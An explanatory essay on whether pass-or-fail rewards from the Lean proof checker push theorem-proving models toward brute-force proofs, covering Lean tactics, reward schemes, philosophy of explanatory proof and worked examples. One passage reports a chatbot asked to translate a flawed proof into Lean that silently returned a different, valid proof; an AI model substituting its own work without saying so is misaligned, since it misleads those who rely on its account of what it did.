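# Do proof-checked rewards favor brute-force arguments over insightful ones?

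## How a proof checker supplies a training reward

A proof-checked reward is a training signal for language models that write mathematical proofs. A program called a proof assistant checks each proof, and the model receives a positive reward if the proof passes and nothing if it fails. No person has to read the proof or supply a solution to compare it with. Google DeepMind used a variant of this signal to train AlphaProof, which solved three of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025, *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*).

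The checker verifies only that a proof is correct, so a page of case-by-case calculation passes as readily as a short argument that shows why the theorem is true. Training might therefore lead models to favor whatever kind of proof is easiest to get past the checker over the kind that mathematicians learn from.

### Lean, tactics and the kernel

Most of this work uses Lean, a programming language in which people write definitions, theorem statements and proofs. In Lean, a statement is a type, and a proof is an object of that type, called a proof term. In an example from Hubert and colleagues, a proof that "P and Q" implies "Q and P" is a function that takes a proof of P paired with a proof of Q and returns the pair in reverse order. A small trusted program, the kernel, checks that the proof term's type matches the theorem statement.

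Writing proof terms by hand is laborious, so people and models mostly write tactics, which are commands that transform the current goal or close it. Lean assembles the proof term from them. The *Introduction* to the textbook *Mathematics in Lean* explains a four-line proof that if n is even, then so is m times n:

```lean
example : ∀ m n : Nat, Even n → Even (m * n) := by
  rintro m n ⟨k, hk⟩
  use m * k
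  rw [hk]
  ring
```

The `rintro` line introduces the two numbers and unpacks the assumption that n is even into a number k and the equation n = k + k, named `hk`. The goal is now to find a number whose double is mn. The `use m * k` line supplies mk, and this choice is the only idea in the proof. Then `rw [hk]` replaces n with k + k in the goal, and `ring` proves the remaining equation, m(k + k) = mk + mk, by routine algebra.

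The textbook's *Introduction* also gives a second proof of the same fact. It introduces the variables and then calls Lean's simplifier with rules about parity. The user never writes the number mk. Lean accepts both proofs, so a reward that depends only on acceptance is the same for both.

The simplifier and `ring` are automation tactics, which search for or compute a proof by themselves. According to Lean's language reference, every tactic produces a term that the kernel then checks, so a bug in a tactic cannot lead Lean to accept a false theorem. Someone training a model on Lean's proof checks therefore doesn't need to limit automation to keep the proofs sound.

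Proofs can also cite earlier results. Lean's main library, mathlib, contains human-reviewed definitions and theorems. The university course notes *Lecture 4 — Introduction to Lean* list about 135,000 definitions and 283,000 theorems in 2026. Coverage is uneven. Hubert and colleagues left geometry out of their olympiad benchmark because mathlib lacked what olympiad-style geometry needs, and they used a separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, for the geometry problem of the 2024 olympiad.

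### Learning from a pass or a fail

Reinforcement learning trains a model on rewards for its own outputs, whereas ordinary training has it imitate examples. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) notes that the reward in theorem proving is usually binary and depends on whether the finished proof succeeds. In ByteDance's *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025), for example, a proof that Lean verifies earns 1, and any other outcome earns −1.

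The method needs theorem statements but no proofs, which is a great attraction. For AlphaProof, Hubert and colleagues had a language model translate about one million ordinary problems into some 80 million formal statements, which the system then tried to prove or disprove. Even a statement that misrepresented the original problem was useful, because the system could still look for a proof or disproof of it. Before reinforcement learning began, however, the developers trained AlphaProof to imitate about 300,000 individual steps from mathlib's human-written proofs. It therefore started with something like the library's style, then learned from its own attempts.

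There are two common ways to use Lean's verdicts to train a model. One is expert iteration, which works in rounds. The model samples several proofs of each statement, Lean filters out the failures, and the developers train the model on the proofs that remain. The updated model can usually prove some statements it couldn't prove before, and it starts the next round. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026) describes this feeding back of successful proofs as one of the main techniques behind recent provers (language models, or systems built on them, that write Lean proofs). Failed attempts have no direct effect on the model. It learns to copy the whole of each successful proof, including any good idea, any detours and any heavy automation.

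Policy-gradient methods directly adjust the model's probabilities, raising them for attempts that did well and lowering them for attempts that did badly. Many provers use a version called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Kim and Yun (2026) describe in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*. The model makes a group of attempts at one theorem. Each attempt scores 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails, and the algorithm subtracts the group's average and divides by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight attempts pass, each success gets an adjusted score of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58, and that score applies to every token (roughly, every word fragment) of the attempt. If one success is an elegant five-line argument and the other a sprawling case analysis, both still get +1.73. If all eight attempts pass, they all get zero, so training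 on a theorem that the model can already prove by brute force every time does not push it toward a better proof.

Finer feedback does not necessarily change this. Lean reports where a failed proof first goes wrong, and Kim and Yun use that information to score individual tactics, giving one value to the sound steps before the first error and another to everything from the error onward. But every tactic in an accepted proof scores 1, so their method treats all accepted proofs alike.

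AlphaProof is a partial exception, because its reward of −1 for each tactic favors short proofs. This penalizes long chains of tactics, but a brute-force argument can still score well. A tactic that sets off a long automatic computation receives the same −1 as one that supplies a cleverly chosen number. When a proof splits into several subgoals, only the longest branch counts toward the score. A split into twenty short cases can therefore score as well as a split into two, although the system still has to find a proof for every case.

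Almost every system runs Lean under a time limit, such as 15 seconds per proof in Kim and Yun's experiments, and a correct proof that takes too long to check earns no reward. Milikic, Bamas and colleagues (2026) note in *Learning Lean Feedback for Efficient Proof-Candidate Evaluation on GPUs* that timeouts withhold rewards from potentially correct proofs. So all proofs that Lean accepts in time earn the same reward, but they are a somewhat smaller set than the correct proofs.

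### Rewarding Lean, or rewarding prose that someone translates into Lean

In the direct pipeline described so far, the prover writes Lean itself. In a translation pipeline, a model writes a proof in ordinary mathematical prose, and a translator, usually another language model, turns it into Lean. The reward for the prose depends on whether the translation passes the proof checker. This approach is appealing because people can read the prose and models tend to write it more fluently than Lean.

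Work on the translation pipeline is at an earlier stage. *Conflict-Aware Fusion* (2025) proposes translating a model's chain of thought into Lean tactics and using the kernel's verdict on each step as a reward. In *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries*, Chen, Zhou and Zhang (2026) used a related design to train a small model on logic puzzles. The model explains each step in prose, states the step's conclusion formally, and lists the earlier steps it depends on. A formal prover then tries to verify each step. A correct answer earns 1.0 if every step is verified and 0.3 otherwise, while a wrong answer in the right format earns 0.1.

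Chen and colleagues arrived at this design after an earlier attempt failed. They had first asked models of the same size to write Lean directly after each piece of reasoning. Few of the scripts compiled, and those that did relied too much on generic tactics such as `simp`, the simplifier. The models had not yet been trained with a reward, so the compile check by itself had left a sample heavy in automation. Expert iteration would then have trained the models on that kind of sample. Larger models write far better Lean, so the observation may not carry over to them.

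Translation can also mean that Lean checks a different argument from the one that earns the reward. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) demonstrate this with two small exercises in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. In one, they gave a chatbot an incorrect proof, based on a wrong factorization, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. The chatbot was supposed to translate that argument into Lean, but it found the right factorization and returned a valid proof. A reward based on Lean's result would have gone to the incorrect argument.

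The other exercise started from a correct proof that the trace of A² (the sum of its diagonal entries) is never negative when A is a real symmetric matrix. The original proof changes to a basis in which A is diagonal, so that the trace becomes a sum of squared eigenvalues. The Lean version skips the change of basis and writes the trace as the sum of the squares of all the entries of A. Both proofs are correct and short, but they use different arguments. Bastounis and colleagues find a similar change of argument in research-level mathematics, in the Lean version of OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can blow up in finite time. One estimate in the original paper requires control of four extra derivatives of a function. The closest Lean theorem requires five, because its proof uses a different auxiliary bound.

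The opposite error also occurs, when a sound piece of prose fails because its Lean counterpart is faulty. In *LeanPRM*, Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026) had a model write proofs that matched each prose step with a Lean step, without any feedback from Lean. They used Lean's verdicts to label the prose and sorted the failures by cause. In more than a third of the failed proofs, the first failure belonged to a class that concerns the formalization, such as a rewrite in the wrong direction or a call to automation that could not close the goal. A language model audited 30 flagged steps from each of these classes and judged between 23 and 28 of them to be mathematically sound. The audit is small and its judge is a model, but the share judged sound was high enough that they discarded all such cases from their training data.

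Without that filter, the reward would penalize good prose for bad Lean translations, presumably most often where an argument is hard to formalize. How strongly any pressure toward easily formalized arguments affects the prose therefore depends on the translator. Almost all of that pressure remains with a weak translator, but a strong one removes much of it by completing the hard formalization or by supplying an unflagged substitute proof.

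### Equal rewards and unequal arguments

Two benchmarks recur in the evidence on trained provers. miniF2F is a collection of formal statements from high-school mathematics competitions. University of Texas at Austin's *PutnamBench* has 672 Lean problems from the Putnam competition, a very hard contest for undergraduates. The best systems now solve all or nearly all of the problems in both. AlphaProof reached 99.6% on a corrected version of miniF2F's test set, and Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover* had solved all 672 PutnamBench problems by August 2026. *Numina Fuse* (2026) cites a leaderboard snapshot from the end of September that lists four other systems with the same score.

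Solve rates like these measure how often a prover succeeds but give very little information about how. One of PutnamBench's easiest problems, from 1988, is to prove that every product ab of two integers greater than 1 has the form xy + xz + yz + 1, where x, y and z are positive integers. The sample solution on the benchmark's page, written by the older model GPT-4o, picks x = a − 1, y = b − 1 and z = 1 and leaves the rest to automation. Its nine short lines contain a real idea followed by routine calculation. A prover could also get a perfect score with proofs that contain hardly any ideas.

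Every accepted proof earns the same reward, but training could still favor some kinds of argument, because a kind that passes more often collects more reward in total. The question is whether this happens and, if so, whether it matters. *ProofOptimizer* (Gu, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) largely assumes that it happens, saying that provers produce convoluted proofs, with redundant steps and needlessly strong automation, because only correctness is rewarded. That description may be right even if the explanation is wrong, since long and clumsy proofs could also come from the model's earlier training or from the demands of Lean itself. The arguments most suspected of benefiting are those that prove inequalities through laborious algebra and automated arithmetic, split a problem into a great many cases, or replace geometric reasoning with coordinates and equations.

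## What makes a proof brute-force or insightful

On a calculator keypad, the digits 1 to 9 form a three-by-three square. Take the three digits of any row, column or main diagonal and write them forwards and then backwards, and the result is a six-digit number such as 123321 or 951159. There are sixteen of these numbers, and 37 divides every one. Lange (2016), in *Explanatory Proofs and Beautiful Proofs*, compares two proofs of this fact. One divides each of the sixteen numbers by 37. The other starts from the observation that the three digits are evenly spaced, so they have the form a, a + d and a + 2d. The six-digit number is then

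111111a + 12210d = 1221(91a + 10d) = 3 × 11 × 37 × (91a + 10d),

which is a multiple of 37 whatever a and d are.

Dividing the sixteen numbers one by one is a brute-force argument because it settles the claim by calculation and case-checking. The algebraic proof is insightful because it shows why the claim holds, and its idea also applies to other numbers, such as 135531, even though 1, 3 and 5 do not lie in a line on the keypad.

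Few examples are this clear. People call a proof brute-force because it is long, full of calculation, ugly, or unilluminating, or because a computer found it by trying millions of possibilities. A proof can have any one of these traits without the others.

### Five properties that come apart

Length is a poor guide to explanatory power. A few substitutions yield the formula for solving cubic equations, and a similar trick works for degree four. Kitcher (1989) points out in *Explanatory Unification and the Causal Structure of the World* that eighteenth-century mathematicians had these derivations, and that Lagrange, among others, still wanted to know why such formulas existed. Galois gave the full answer with a theory that provides a general criterion for when an equation has such a formula. Developing that theory takes a good part of a university course, so the explanation is far longer than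 the derivations.

Nor does length track the amount of calculation. A one-line Lean proof can call an automation tactic that carries out thousands of steps, while a long one may consist mostly of definitions and named lemmas. (Lemmas that a proof states once and uses repeatedly make it shorter, so compression does carry some information about structure.)

Calculation can be part of an explanation, as in the algebraic keypad proof, where the expansion starts from a property that all sixteen numbers share. A proof can also fail to explain its result without containing any calculation. Lange quotes the *Port-Royal Logic* of 1662, which criticizes proofs by contradiction for forcing the reader to agree without showing why the result is true.

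Heavy search is no evidence that the finished proof is a brute-force argument, because the amount of search only describes how the proof was found. In 1903 the American mathematician Frank Nelson Cole showed that 2⁶⁷ − 1 is not prime by multiplying 193,707,721 by 761,838,257,287. Anyone can check the multiplication by hand in a few minutes, but finding the two factors reportedly took Cole "three years of Sundays". A prover may likewise make thousands of failed attempts before it finds a short, elegant argument.

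Elegance is harder to separate from the rest, because mathematicians themselves often equate it with simplicity. Inglis and Aberdein (2014), in *Beauty Is Not Simplicity*, tested that equation. They asked 255 mathematicians, 146 of them doctoral students, to think of a proof they had recently read or refereed. The participants then rated how accurately each of 80 adjectives described it, on a five-point scale. A factor analysis, which looks for groups of adjectives whose ratings rise and fall together, produced four dimensions:

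- **Aesthetics:** striking, ingenious, deep, beautiful.
- **Intricacy:** dense, difficult, tedious, with "simple" at the opposite end.
- **Utility:** practical, informative, useful.
- **Precision:** careful, precise, rigorous.

Inglis and Aberdein set aside a fifth factor, made up of words that hardly anyone applied to their chosen proof, such as "careless" and "flimsy". The five factors together accounted for 44.7% of the variation in the ratings, so the scheme leaves out much of what mathematicians notice in a proof.

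The correlation between "beautiful" and "simple" was 0.08, not statistically distinguishable from zero. "Beautiful" correlated with "enlightening" (0.57) and "insightful" (0.53), but only weakly with "explanatory" (0.20). This fits poorly with Lange's conjecture that all explanatory proofs are beautiful, or at least not ugly. The results also show that "insightful" is ambiguous. Respondents grouped it with "ingenious" and "profound", whereas they tended to call a proof explanatory if it was useful, precise and not too intricate. So when people ordinarily call a proof insightful, they are partly praising its cleverness, and a clever proof may explain very little.

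The participants were volunteers, and each rated a different proof from memory. The survey is good evidence of how mathematicians use these words, but it can't establish which proofs the words accurately describe.

### What it takes to explain a theorem

The philosopher Mark Steiner proposed an influential definition of explanatory proof in 1978, and *Mathematicians' assessments of the explanatory value of proofs* (Mejía Ramos, Evans and colleagues, 2021) quotes its central passage. By his definition, an explanatory proof refers to a "characterizing property" of something in the theorem, meaning one that distinguishes it from others in the same family. The proof must also make it evident that the result depends on this property. If we substitute a different object from the family, the theorem should fail, and we should be able to see how the theorem changes as the object varies.

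Steiner's example is a proof that √2 is irrational, in which the reader can see exactly what the result depends on. If √2 were a fraction a/b, then a² would equal 2b². But the prime 2 appears an even number of times in the factorization of a² and an odd number of times in that of 2b², so the two cannot be equal. With 4 in place of 2, the factor 4 contributes two extra 2s, so both counts are even and the contradiction disappears, as it should, because √4 is a whole number. With 3 in place of 2, the argument works again if one counts 3s.

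One problem with the definition is that Steiner never says what a "family" is, as Weber and Verhoeven (2002) note in *Explanatory Proofs in Mathematics*. Lange also offers a counterexample, based on the fact that 6 divides the product of any three consecutive natural numbers. One proof observes that at least one of the three is even and exactly one is a multiple of 3. Another works by induction, starting from 1 × 2 × 3 and showing that each product differs from the next by a multiple of 6. The inductive proof can be adapted to four consecutive numbers and the divisor 24, so it seems to pass Steiner's test. Yet Lange thinks it doesn't fully explain the result, because it treats the first triple as a special case and never identifies what all the triples have in common. According to D'Alessandro (2020), in *Mathematical Explanation Beyond Explanatory Proof*, Steiner's theory is no longer popular.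 Its advice to vary the object and see what happens to the proof is still useful.

Kitcher ties explanation to generality. If a very smooth function is negative at one end of an interval and positive at the other, it must be zero somewhere between. A picture makes this obvious, since a curve drawn without lifting the pencil has to cross the axis. Bernard Bolzano wanted a proof based on the properties of the real numbers instead, and Karl Weierstrass later completed one. That proof extends to every continuous function, including ones too jagged to draw. Kitcher thinks explanatory derivations typically resemble derivations of more general results, while non-explanatory ones work only in the local case. His full theory, as Lange summarizes it, is that explanations follow argument patterns from the best available collection, the one that derives the most facts from the fewest and most tightly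 constrained patterns.

Lange objects that brute force does rather well by this standard. Coordinate geometry is a very unifying pattern because it turns many theorems about figures into algebra. For example, if two points are marked on one of the equal sides of an isosceles trapezoid and the matching two on the other, the lines joining the upper point on each side to the lower point on the opposite side have the same length. A proof can assign coordinates and compute both lengths, but it doesn't identify the reason they are equal, which is that the figure is its own mirror image. Kitcher could reply that a pattern that fits almost any problem is not tightly constrained. Even so, the objection shows that "reusable" is too weak a requirement. An automation tactic such as `nlinarith`, which searches for proofs of inequalities, is reusable on thousands of unrelated goals without supplying an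 idea about any of them.

Lange's own account begins with whatever is striking about the theorem. Suppose that a machine picks a number p between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, and someone makes a coin that lands heads with probability p. After n tosses, every number of heads from 0 to n turns out to have the same probability, 1/(n + 1). One proof writes the probability of r heads as an integral,

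∫₀¹ C(n, r) pʳ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʳ dp,

where C(n, r) is the number of ways to choose which r tosses land heads. It then integrates by parts again and again until nearly everything cancels. The equal probabilities appear at the end as if by luck.

The other proof, which Lange takes from the mathematician Paul Zeitz, uses the same machine to decide the tosses. For each toss the machine picks another random number, and the toss counts as heads if that number is below p. There are now n + 1 random numbers, including p, and the number of heads is how many of the others are below p. When the numbers are ordered by size, p is equally likely to be in any position, and this symmetry in the setup explains why every number of heads is equally likely.

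According to Lange, a proof explains a theorem when it uses a feature of the problem similar to the one that stands out in the result, such as its symmetry, its simplicity or the fact that it holds in every case. He says a brute-force proof "is not selective" because it plugs in everything without setting anything aside as irrelevant.

On Lange's account, if nothing stands out in a result, an explanation has nothing to add to a proof. His example is that the integral of x³ − 5x + 2 from 1 to 3 equals 4. Some striking results may have no explanation either. Lange mentions Morley's theorem, that the lines dividing a triangle's angles into thirds meet to form an equilateral triangle, as a beautiful result for which nobody has found an explanatory proof. When a prover settles either kind of statement by calculation, there may be no better proof to find.

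Thurston (1994) argues in *On proof and progress in mathematics* that mathematicians advance human understanding of mathematics, and that proving theorems is only part of that work. His view gives a reason to care about the difference between brute-force and insightful proofs, but he doesn't offer a test for telling them apart.

Thurston was also defending himself. According to *Mathematical Illustration* (2026), Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn had published a paper against speculative mathematics and cited his geometrization work as an example, since he never fully published the proof. In their *Response to comments on “Theoretical mathematics”*, Jaffe and Quinn wrote that understanding comes on many levels, and that Thurston was describing the level a teacher might want to instill in students. They disagreed with him about how much rigor mathematics needs. Lean's kernel guarantees that a machine-written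 proof is rigorous, but it can't supply the understanding Thurston wanted.

### Three hard cases

The four-color theorem states that four colors are enough to color any map so that neighboring regions differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 using a great deal of computer time. Their proof is the standard example of brute force, but it has two very different parts.

The reduction starts with the smallest map that needs five colors, supposing one exists. One can assume that exactly three regions meet at every corner. Euler's formula then implies that if each region with k borders gets the number 6 − k, these numbers add up to 12. Some region must therefore have five borders or fewer. A region with at most four borders cannot occur in the smallest map, because one could shrink it away, color the smaller map with four colors and, perhaps after some recoloring, put it back.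 This argument fails for a single region with five borders, so Appel and Haken looked at larger clusters of regions. They redistributed the numbers between neighboring regions to show that every map contains at least one cluster from a finite list. They then had to show that no cluster on the list can occur in a smallest counterexample.

A computer did that checking for nearly 2,000 clusters, though a later proof needed only 633. The reduction is an idea by any of the accounts above, and graph theorists have used its method of redistributing numbers, called discharging, on many other problems. The checking is brute force because it gives no common reason why all the clusters on the list behave as they do.

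López-Corona (2026), in *From Authorial Mathematics to Studio Mathematics*, recalls that the proof led philosophers to ask whether an argument too large for a person to survey counts as a proof at all. Georges Gonthier's later version, checked by a proof assistant, removed any serious doubt that the theorem is true. But Thurston had read the controversy as a sign of a "continuing desire for human understanding of a proof", not mainly as doubt about the theorem. It makes more sense to judge the reduction and the checking separately, because a single label for the whole proof hides the difference between them.

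Inequalities pose a different problem. For all real numbers a, b and c,

(a² + b² + c²)² ≥ 3(a³b + b³c + c³a).

This inequality is due to the Romanian mathematician Vasile Cîrtoaje, and it has a very short proof. The left side minus the right side equals half the sum of three squares:

(a² − 2ab + bc − c² + ca)², (b² − 2bc + ca − a² + ab)² and (c² − 2ca + ab − b² + bc)².

Squares are never negative, so the inequality follows. Anyone can verify the identity by multiplying out, and Lean's `ring` tactic does so immediately. The proof is short and arguably elegant, and it shows that the two sides of the inequality are equal exactly when all three squares are zero. But it doesn't show where the squares came from or whether a similar identity exists for other exponents on the right-hand side.

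In 1949 the mathematician George Pólya introduced the "motivated proof", in which the reader can see why each step was worth trying. Frieder, Bayer and colleagues (2024) argue in *Data for Mathematical Copilots* that motivated proofs would give models a better training signal. The three squares fall far short of that standard. Unless a derivation comes with them, the proof is brute-force, however short it is. By contrast, the inequality a² + b² + c² ≥ ab + bc + ca follows from the squares of a − b, b − c and c − a. Those squares measure how far the three numbers are from being equal, so they explain why the inequality holds as well as proving it.

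In some proofs by cases, the cases are the interesting part, even though such proofs have a bad reputation. Lange quotes G. H. Hardy's remark that enumeration by cases is "one of the duller forms of mathematical argument". The classification of regular polyhedra is an exception, because a single principle generates all the cases and each produces a new object. At least three identical faces meet at every corner, and their angles must add up to less than 360°. Three, four or five triangles can meet at a corner, but only three squares or three pentagons, and three hexagons already reach 360°. These five cases lead to the tetrahedron, octahedron, icosahedron, cube and dodecahedron.

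A proof with only two cases can be more brute-force than the polyhedron proof, which has more. One standard proof that 1 + 2 + … + n = n(n + 1)/2 pairs the first number with the last, the second with the second-to-last, and so on, and deals separately with odd n, where the middle number has no partner. Both cases give the same formula, seemingly by coincidence. Lange prefers the version that writes the sum forwards and backwards, one above the other, so that each of the n columns adds up to n + 1. This shows that the numbers balance around their midpoint whether or not the midpoint is one of them. Asking whether the cases conceal a common reason is therefore a better test of brute force than counting them.

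### Whether insight depends on the reader

All these verdicts rely on somebody's sense of what explains what, which mathematicians may not share. In *Diversity in Proof Appraisal*, Inglis and Aberdein (2014) showed 112 mathematicians the same half-page proof that, for any finite set of points not all on one line, some line passes through exactly two of them. The proof came from *Proofs from the Book*, a collection of supposedly perfect proofs. The mathematicians disagreed widely on all four dimensions from the earlier survey. For aesthetics, about 60% rated the proof below the midpoint and 32% above. Neither research area nor career stage predicted their ratings.

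If insight is just a reader's reaction, a claim that training favors brute force would depend as much on the judges as on the proofs. Readers' reactions do vary with their understanding. In *Does understanding moderate aesthetic appraisals of proofs?*, Kinnear and Inglis (2025) found a moderate association between how well undergraduates said they understood a proof and how highly they rated its aesthetics.

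Inglis and Aberdein inferred that mathematicians probably also disagree about how explanatory a proof is, because one can approximate a proof's ratings for "explanatory" from its scores on the four dimensions. The approximation is rough, since by the figures in their earlier survey, the four dimensions account for only about a third of the variation in those ratings.

Asking mathematicians directly which proofs explain better gives a different result. Mejía Ramos and colleagues showed 38 research mathematicians pairs of proofs that if x³ − 6x² + 11x − 6 = 2x − 2, then x is 1 or 4, and asked which proof in each pair better explained why the statement holds. The mathematicians made 760 choices among nine proofs. The researchers repeatedly split them into two groups and compared the groups' rankings, which had an average correlation of 0.95, where 1 would be perfect agreement. An ordinary factorization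 ranked first, a visual proof second to last, and a numerical computation last. A proof by contradiction ranked fairly high, despite the *Port-Royal Logic*'s objection to such proofs. The mathematicians' agreement also counts somewhat against Lange, since nothing about this equation is very striking.

People who disagree about how good a single proof is can still agree about which of two proofs is better. *Comparing Mathematical Explanations* (Wilhelm, 2023) gives a philosophical account of when one proof is "at least as explanatory as" another.

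Comparing proofs has its own weakness, because presentation can affect the judgments. Two of the nine proofs used the same factorization, one in a short paragraph and the other in two columns with every step spelled out. They scored 1.52 and −0.18 on the study's scale, which implies that a mathematician would prefer the shorter proof about 85% of the time. Presentation evidently mattered even though the instructions had told participants to ignore how an audience might receive the proofs. This seriously complicates comparisons of Lean proofs, which often spell out steps that a mathematician would skip, because a reader might mark down a good idea for the code around it.

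Some parts of the judgment depend less on taste. Two readers can usually agree on how many cases a proof has, whether it uses a lemma more than once, and which steps are routine calculation. They can also change a hypothesis and see whether the argument still works. None of these checks measures insight by itself, but together they leave readers less to disagree about.

### Working definitions

A brute-force argument proves a claim mainly by calculation, enumeration or case-checking, without identifying a feature of the problem that explains the result. An insightful argument proves a claim through an idea that shows why it holds and that other proofs can reuse. The idea must concern the problem itself, so a routine that works on almost any problem does not count.

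Brute-force and insightful are the ends of a scale, and the labels can apply to parts of a proof as well as to the whole. They are most reliable for comparing two proofs of the same statement. A prover that uses brute force has missed something only if a more insightful proof of that statement exists. The definitions don't depend on length, elegance or the amount of search. Measurements of machine-written proofs mostly count lines, tactics and cases, which are direct evidence of length and calculation but only indirect evidence of insight.

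## Which arguments are cheap to write in Lean

An argument that takes two lines on paper may take two lines of Lean or two hundred. Arguments also differ in how much library support and checking time they need before Lean accepts them. Automation tactics make some kinds of calculation almost effortless to formalize, whereas a step that readers grasp at a glance can require pages of code.

The effort needed to formalize a proof is different from the difficulty of the mathematics. Cole spent years finding the factors of 2⁶⁷ − 1, but a Lean proof that the number is not prime only has to state the two factors and multiply them with a tactic.

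### Inequalities

The tactic `linarith` proves an inequality by adding up multiples of known ones. As Mathlib's *linarith* page explains, it works by contradiction:

1. The tactic assumes that the goal is false and adds this assumption to the known facts.
2. It rearranges each fact into a comparison with zero: t < 0, t ≤ 0 or t = 0.
3. It searches for whole-number multiples of these expressions, none of them negative, that add up to exactly zero. The sum must include at least one strict inequality, t < 0.
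4. It checks the sum with a tactic such as `ring`. Every term is at most zero and at least one is below zero, so the sum has to be negative. But it is also zero, so 0 < 0, which is absurd.

By default, the search uses the simplex algorithm, a standard method from linear programming. The last step checks the search's result, so nobody has to trust the search itself. Over the real numbers, the search always succeeds if the facts, read as linear inequalities, contradict each other.

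A variant called `nlinarith` adds some facts before the search so that it can handle products and powers. For every square that appears in the goal or the known facts, it adds the fact that the square is not negative. It then multiplies the known comparisons in pairs and adds the results. If x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 0 are known, for example, it adds xy ≥ 0. The user can supply further facts as hints, as in this proof that a² + b² + c² ≥ ab + bc + ca:

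```lean
example (a b c : ℝ) : a*b + b*c + c*a ≤ a^2 + b^2 + c^2 := by
  nlinarith [sq_nonneg (a - b), sq_nonneg (b - c), sq_nonneg (c - a)]
```

The hints say that (a − b)², (b − c)² and (c − a)² are not negative. The tactic assumes that the inequality is false, which means that a² + b² + c² − ab − bc − ca < 0. It then needs a combination that adds up to zero, and this one works:

2(a² + b² + c² − ab − bc − ca) − (a − b)² − (b − c)² − (c − a)² = 0.

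The left side is zero for all a, b and c, yet the assumption makes it negative. A person would use the same identity directly: twice the difference between the two sides of the original inequality is a sum of three squares. The differences a − b, b − c and c − a appear nowhere in the statement, so the tactic would not add their squares by itself. The user supplies these squares and the tactic does the remaining algebra, so this Lean proof is as insightful as the one on paper.

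At other times `nlinarith` finds a proof that no person would write. Dvořák (2023), in *Why does `nlinarith` succeed?*, asked other Lean users why the tactic could prove without hints that 2x² − 6x + 9 is never negative, but could not do the same for x² − 6x + 9. On paper both are easy, since x² − 6x + 9 is (x − 3)² and the other expression is x² + (x − 3)². Mario Carneiro replied with the combination that the tactic had found. If p stands for 2x² − 6x + 9, it is

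−81 + 18p − 4x⁴ + 4x²p − p².

If p were negative, no term here could be positive and the first would be −81, so the total would be negative. But multiplying everything out shows that the total is zero for every x. The proof is correct, but it doesn't show that p is a sum of two squares. Dvořák also found that the tactic could handle 20x² − 60x + 90 but not 19x² − 60x + 90, and never learned to predict when it would succeed. Whether an inequality is easy to prove in Lean can therefore depend on algebraic details unrelated to why it is true.

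Readers were already arguing about proofs of this kind in 2022, when OpenAI's *Solving (some) formal math olympiad problems* (2022) announced a prover trained by expert iteration. Two of the problems it solved came from the International Mathematical Olympiad in adapted form. One, from 1964, concerns a triangle with sides a, b and c:

a²(b + c − a) + b²(c + a − b) + c²(a + b − c) ≤ 3abc.

The prover's proof was a single call to `nlinarith` with the squares of the three differences as hints. *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning* (2022), the accompanying paper, stressed that the model had generated the hints and that the tactic needed them. Skeptical readers replied that the tactic had supplied most of the proof, and one said a problem in combinatorics or number theory would have been more impressive.

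Both sides had a point, as one can see by working out a combination that proves the result. The right side of the inequality minus the left equals

½[(b + c − a)(b − c)² + (c + a − b)(c − a)² + (a + b − c)(a − b)²].

The sum of any two sides of a triangle is greater than the third, so no bracketed expression is negative. The hints supply the squares, the hypotheses supply the other factors, and `nlinarith` multiplies them in pairs. The model had to pick the differences for its hints, but it didn't have to find the identity or match each square to a side.

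In another of the prover's solutions, the hints have no visible connection to the usual idea. The problem, from a 1990 American competition, gives the values of ax + by, ax² + by², ax³ + by³ and ax⁴ + by⁴ as 3, 7, 16 and 42, and asks for ax⁵ + by⁵. A person can use the fact that each value equals (x + y) times the one before it minus xy times the one before that. The given values then force x + y = −14 and xy = −38, so the answer is 42 × (−14) + 16 × 38 = 20. The Lean statement already contained the 20, and the model proved it with `nlinarith` and four squares as hints. *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning* notes that two of the squares were unnecessary. The other two were (x − y)² and (x + y − 2)², and the 2 has no obvious connection to x + y = −14.

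Unnecessary hints make a proof fail only if they slow it down too much. A short list of guesses adds little time, but the number of pairs to multiply grows roughly with the square of the number of facts, so a long list can exhaust the time limit.

### Checking every case

In a problem from the 2002 AMC 12, an American high-school competition, students had to find the sum of the squares of three consecutive positive integers whose product is 8 times their sum. miniF2F includes the problem as `amc12b_2002_p7`, with the answer, 77, in the statement.

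A person would call the middle number n. The sum of the three numbers is 3n, so

(n − 1)n(n + 1) = 24n.

Canceling n leaves n² − 1 = 24, so n = 5, the numbers are 4, 5 and 6, and their squares add up to 77. If we replace the 8 with k, the same argument gives n² = 3k + 1, so a solution exists only if 3k + 1 is a perfect square. For example, there is a solution for k = 1, 5 and 8, but not for k = 2.

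Kimina-Prover, a language model trained on Lean's verdicts, proved the result differently. Liang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Solving More Challenging IMO Problems via Decoupled Reasoning and Proving*, print its proof and blame the pass-or-fail reward for reliance on such tactics. The proof calls the smallest number a, writes the others as a + 1 and a + 2, and then does most of its work in two steps:

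```lean
have : a ≤ 6 := by nlinarith [/- hints omitted -/]
interval_cases a <;> omega
```

After `nlinarith` proves that a is at most 6, `interval_cases` splits the proof into cases. According to Mathlib's *Case bash on variables in finite intervals* page, this tactic searches the known facts for a lower and an upper bound on a variable, then creates a goal for each whole number in that range. Here it creates six goals, and `<;>` runs `omega` on each one.

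| a | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product of the three numbers | 6 | 24 | 60 | 120 | 210 | 336 |
| 8 times their sum | 48 | 72 | 96 | 120 | 144 | 168 |

Only a = 4 satisfies the equation. In the other five cases, the hypothesis becomes a false statement about specific numbers, such as 6 = 48, and `omega` uses the contradiction to close the goal. The rest of the proof substitutes b = 5 and c = 6 and adds the squares.

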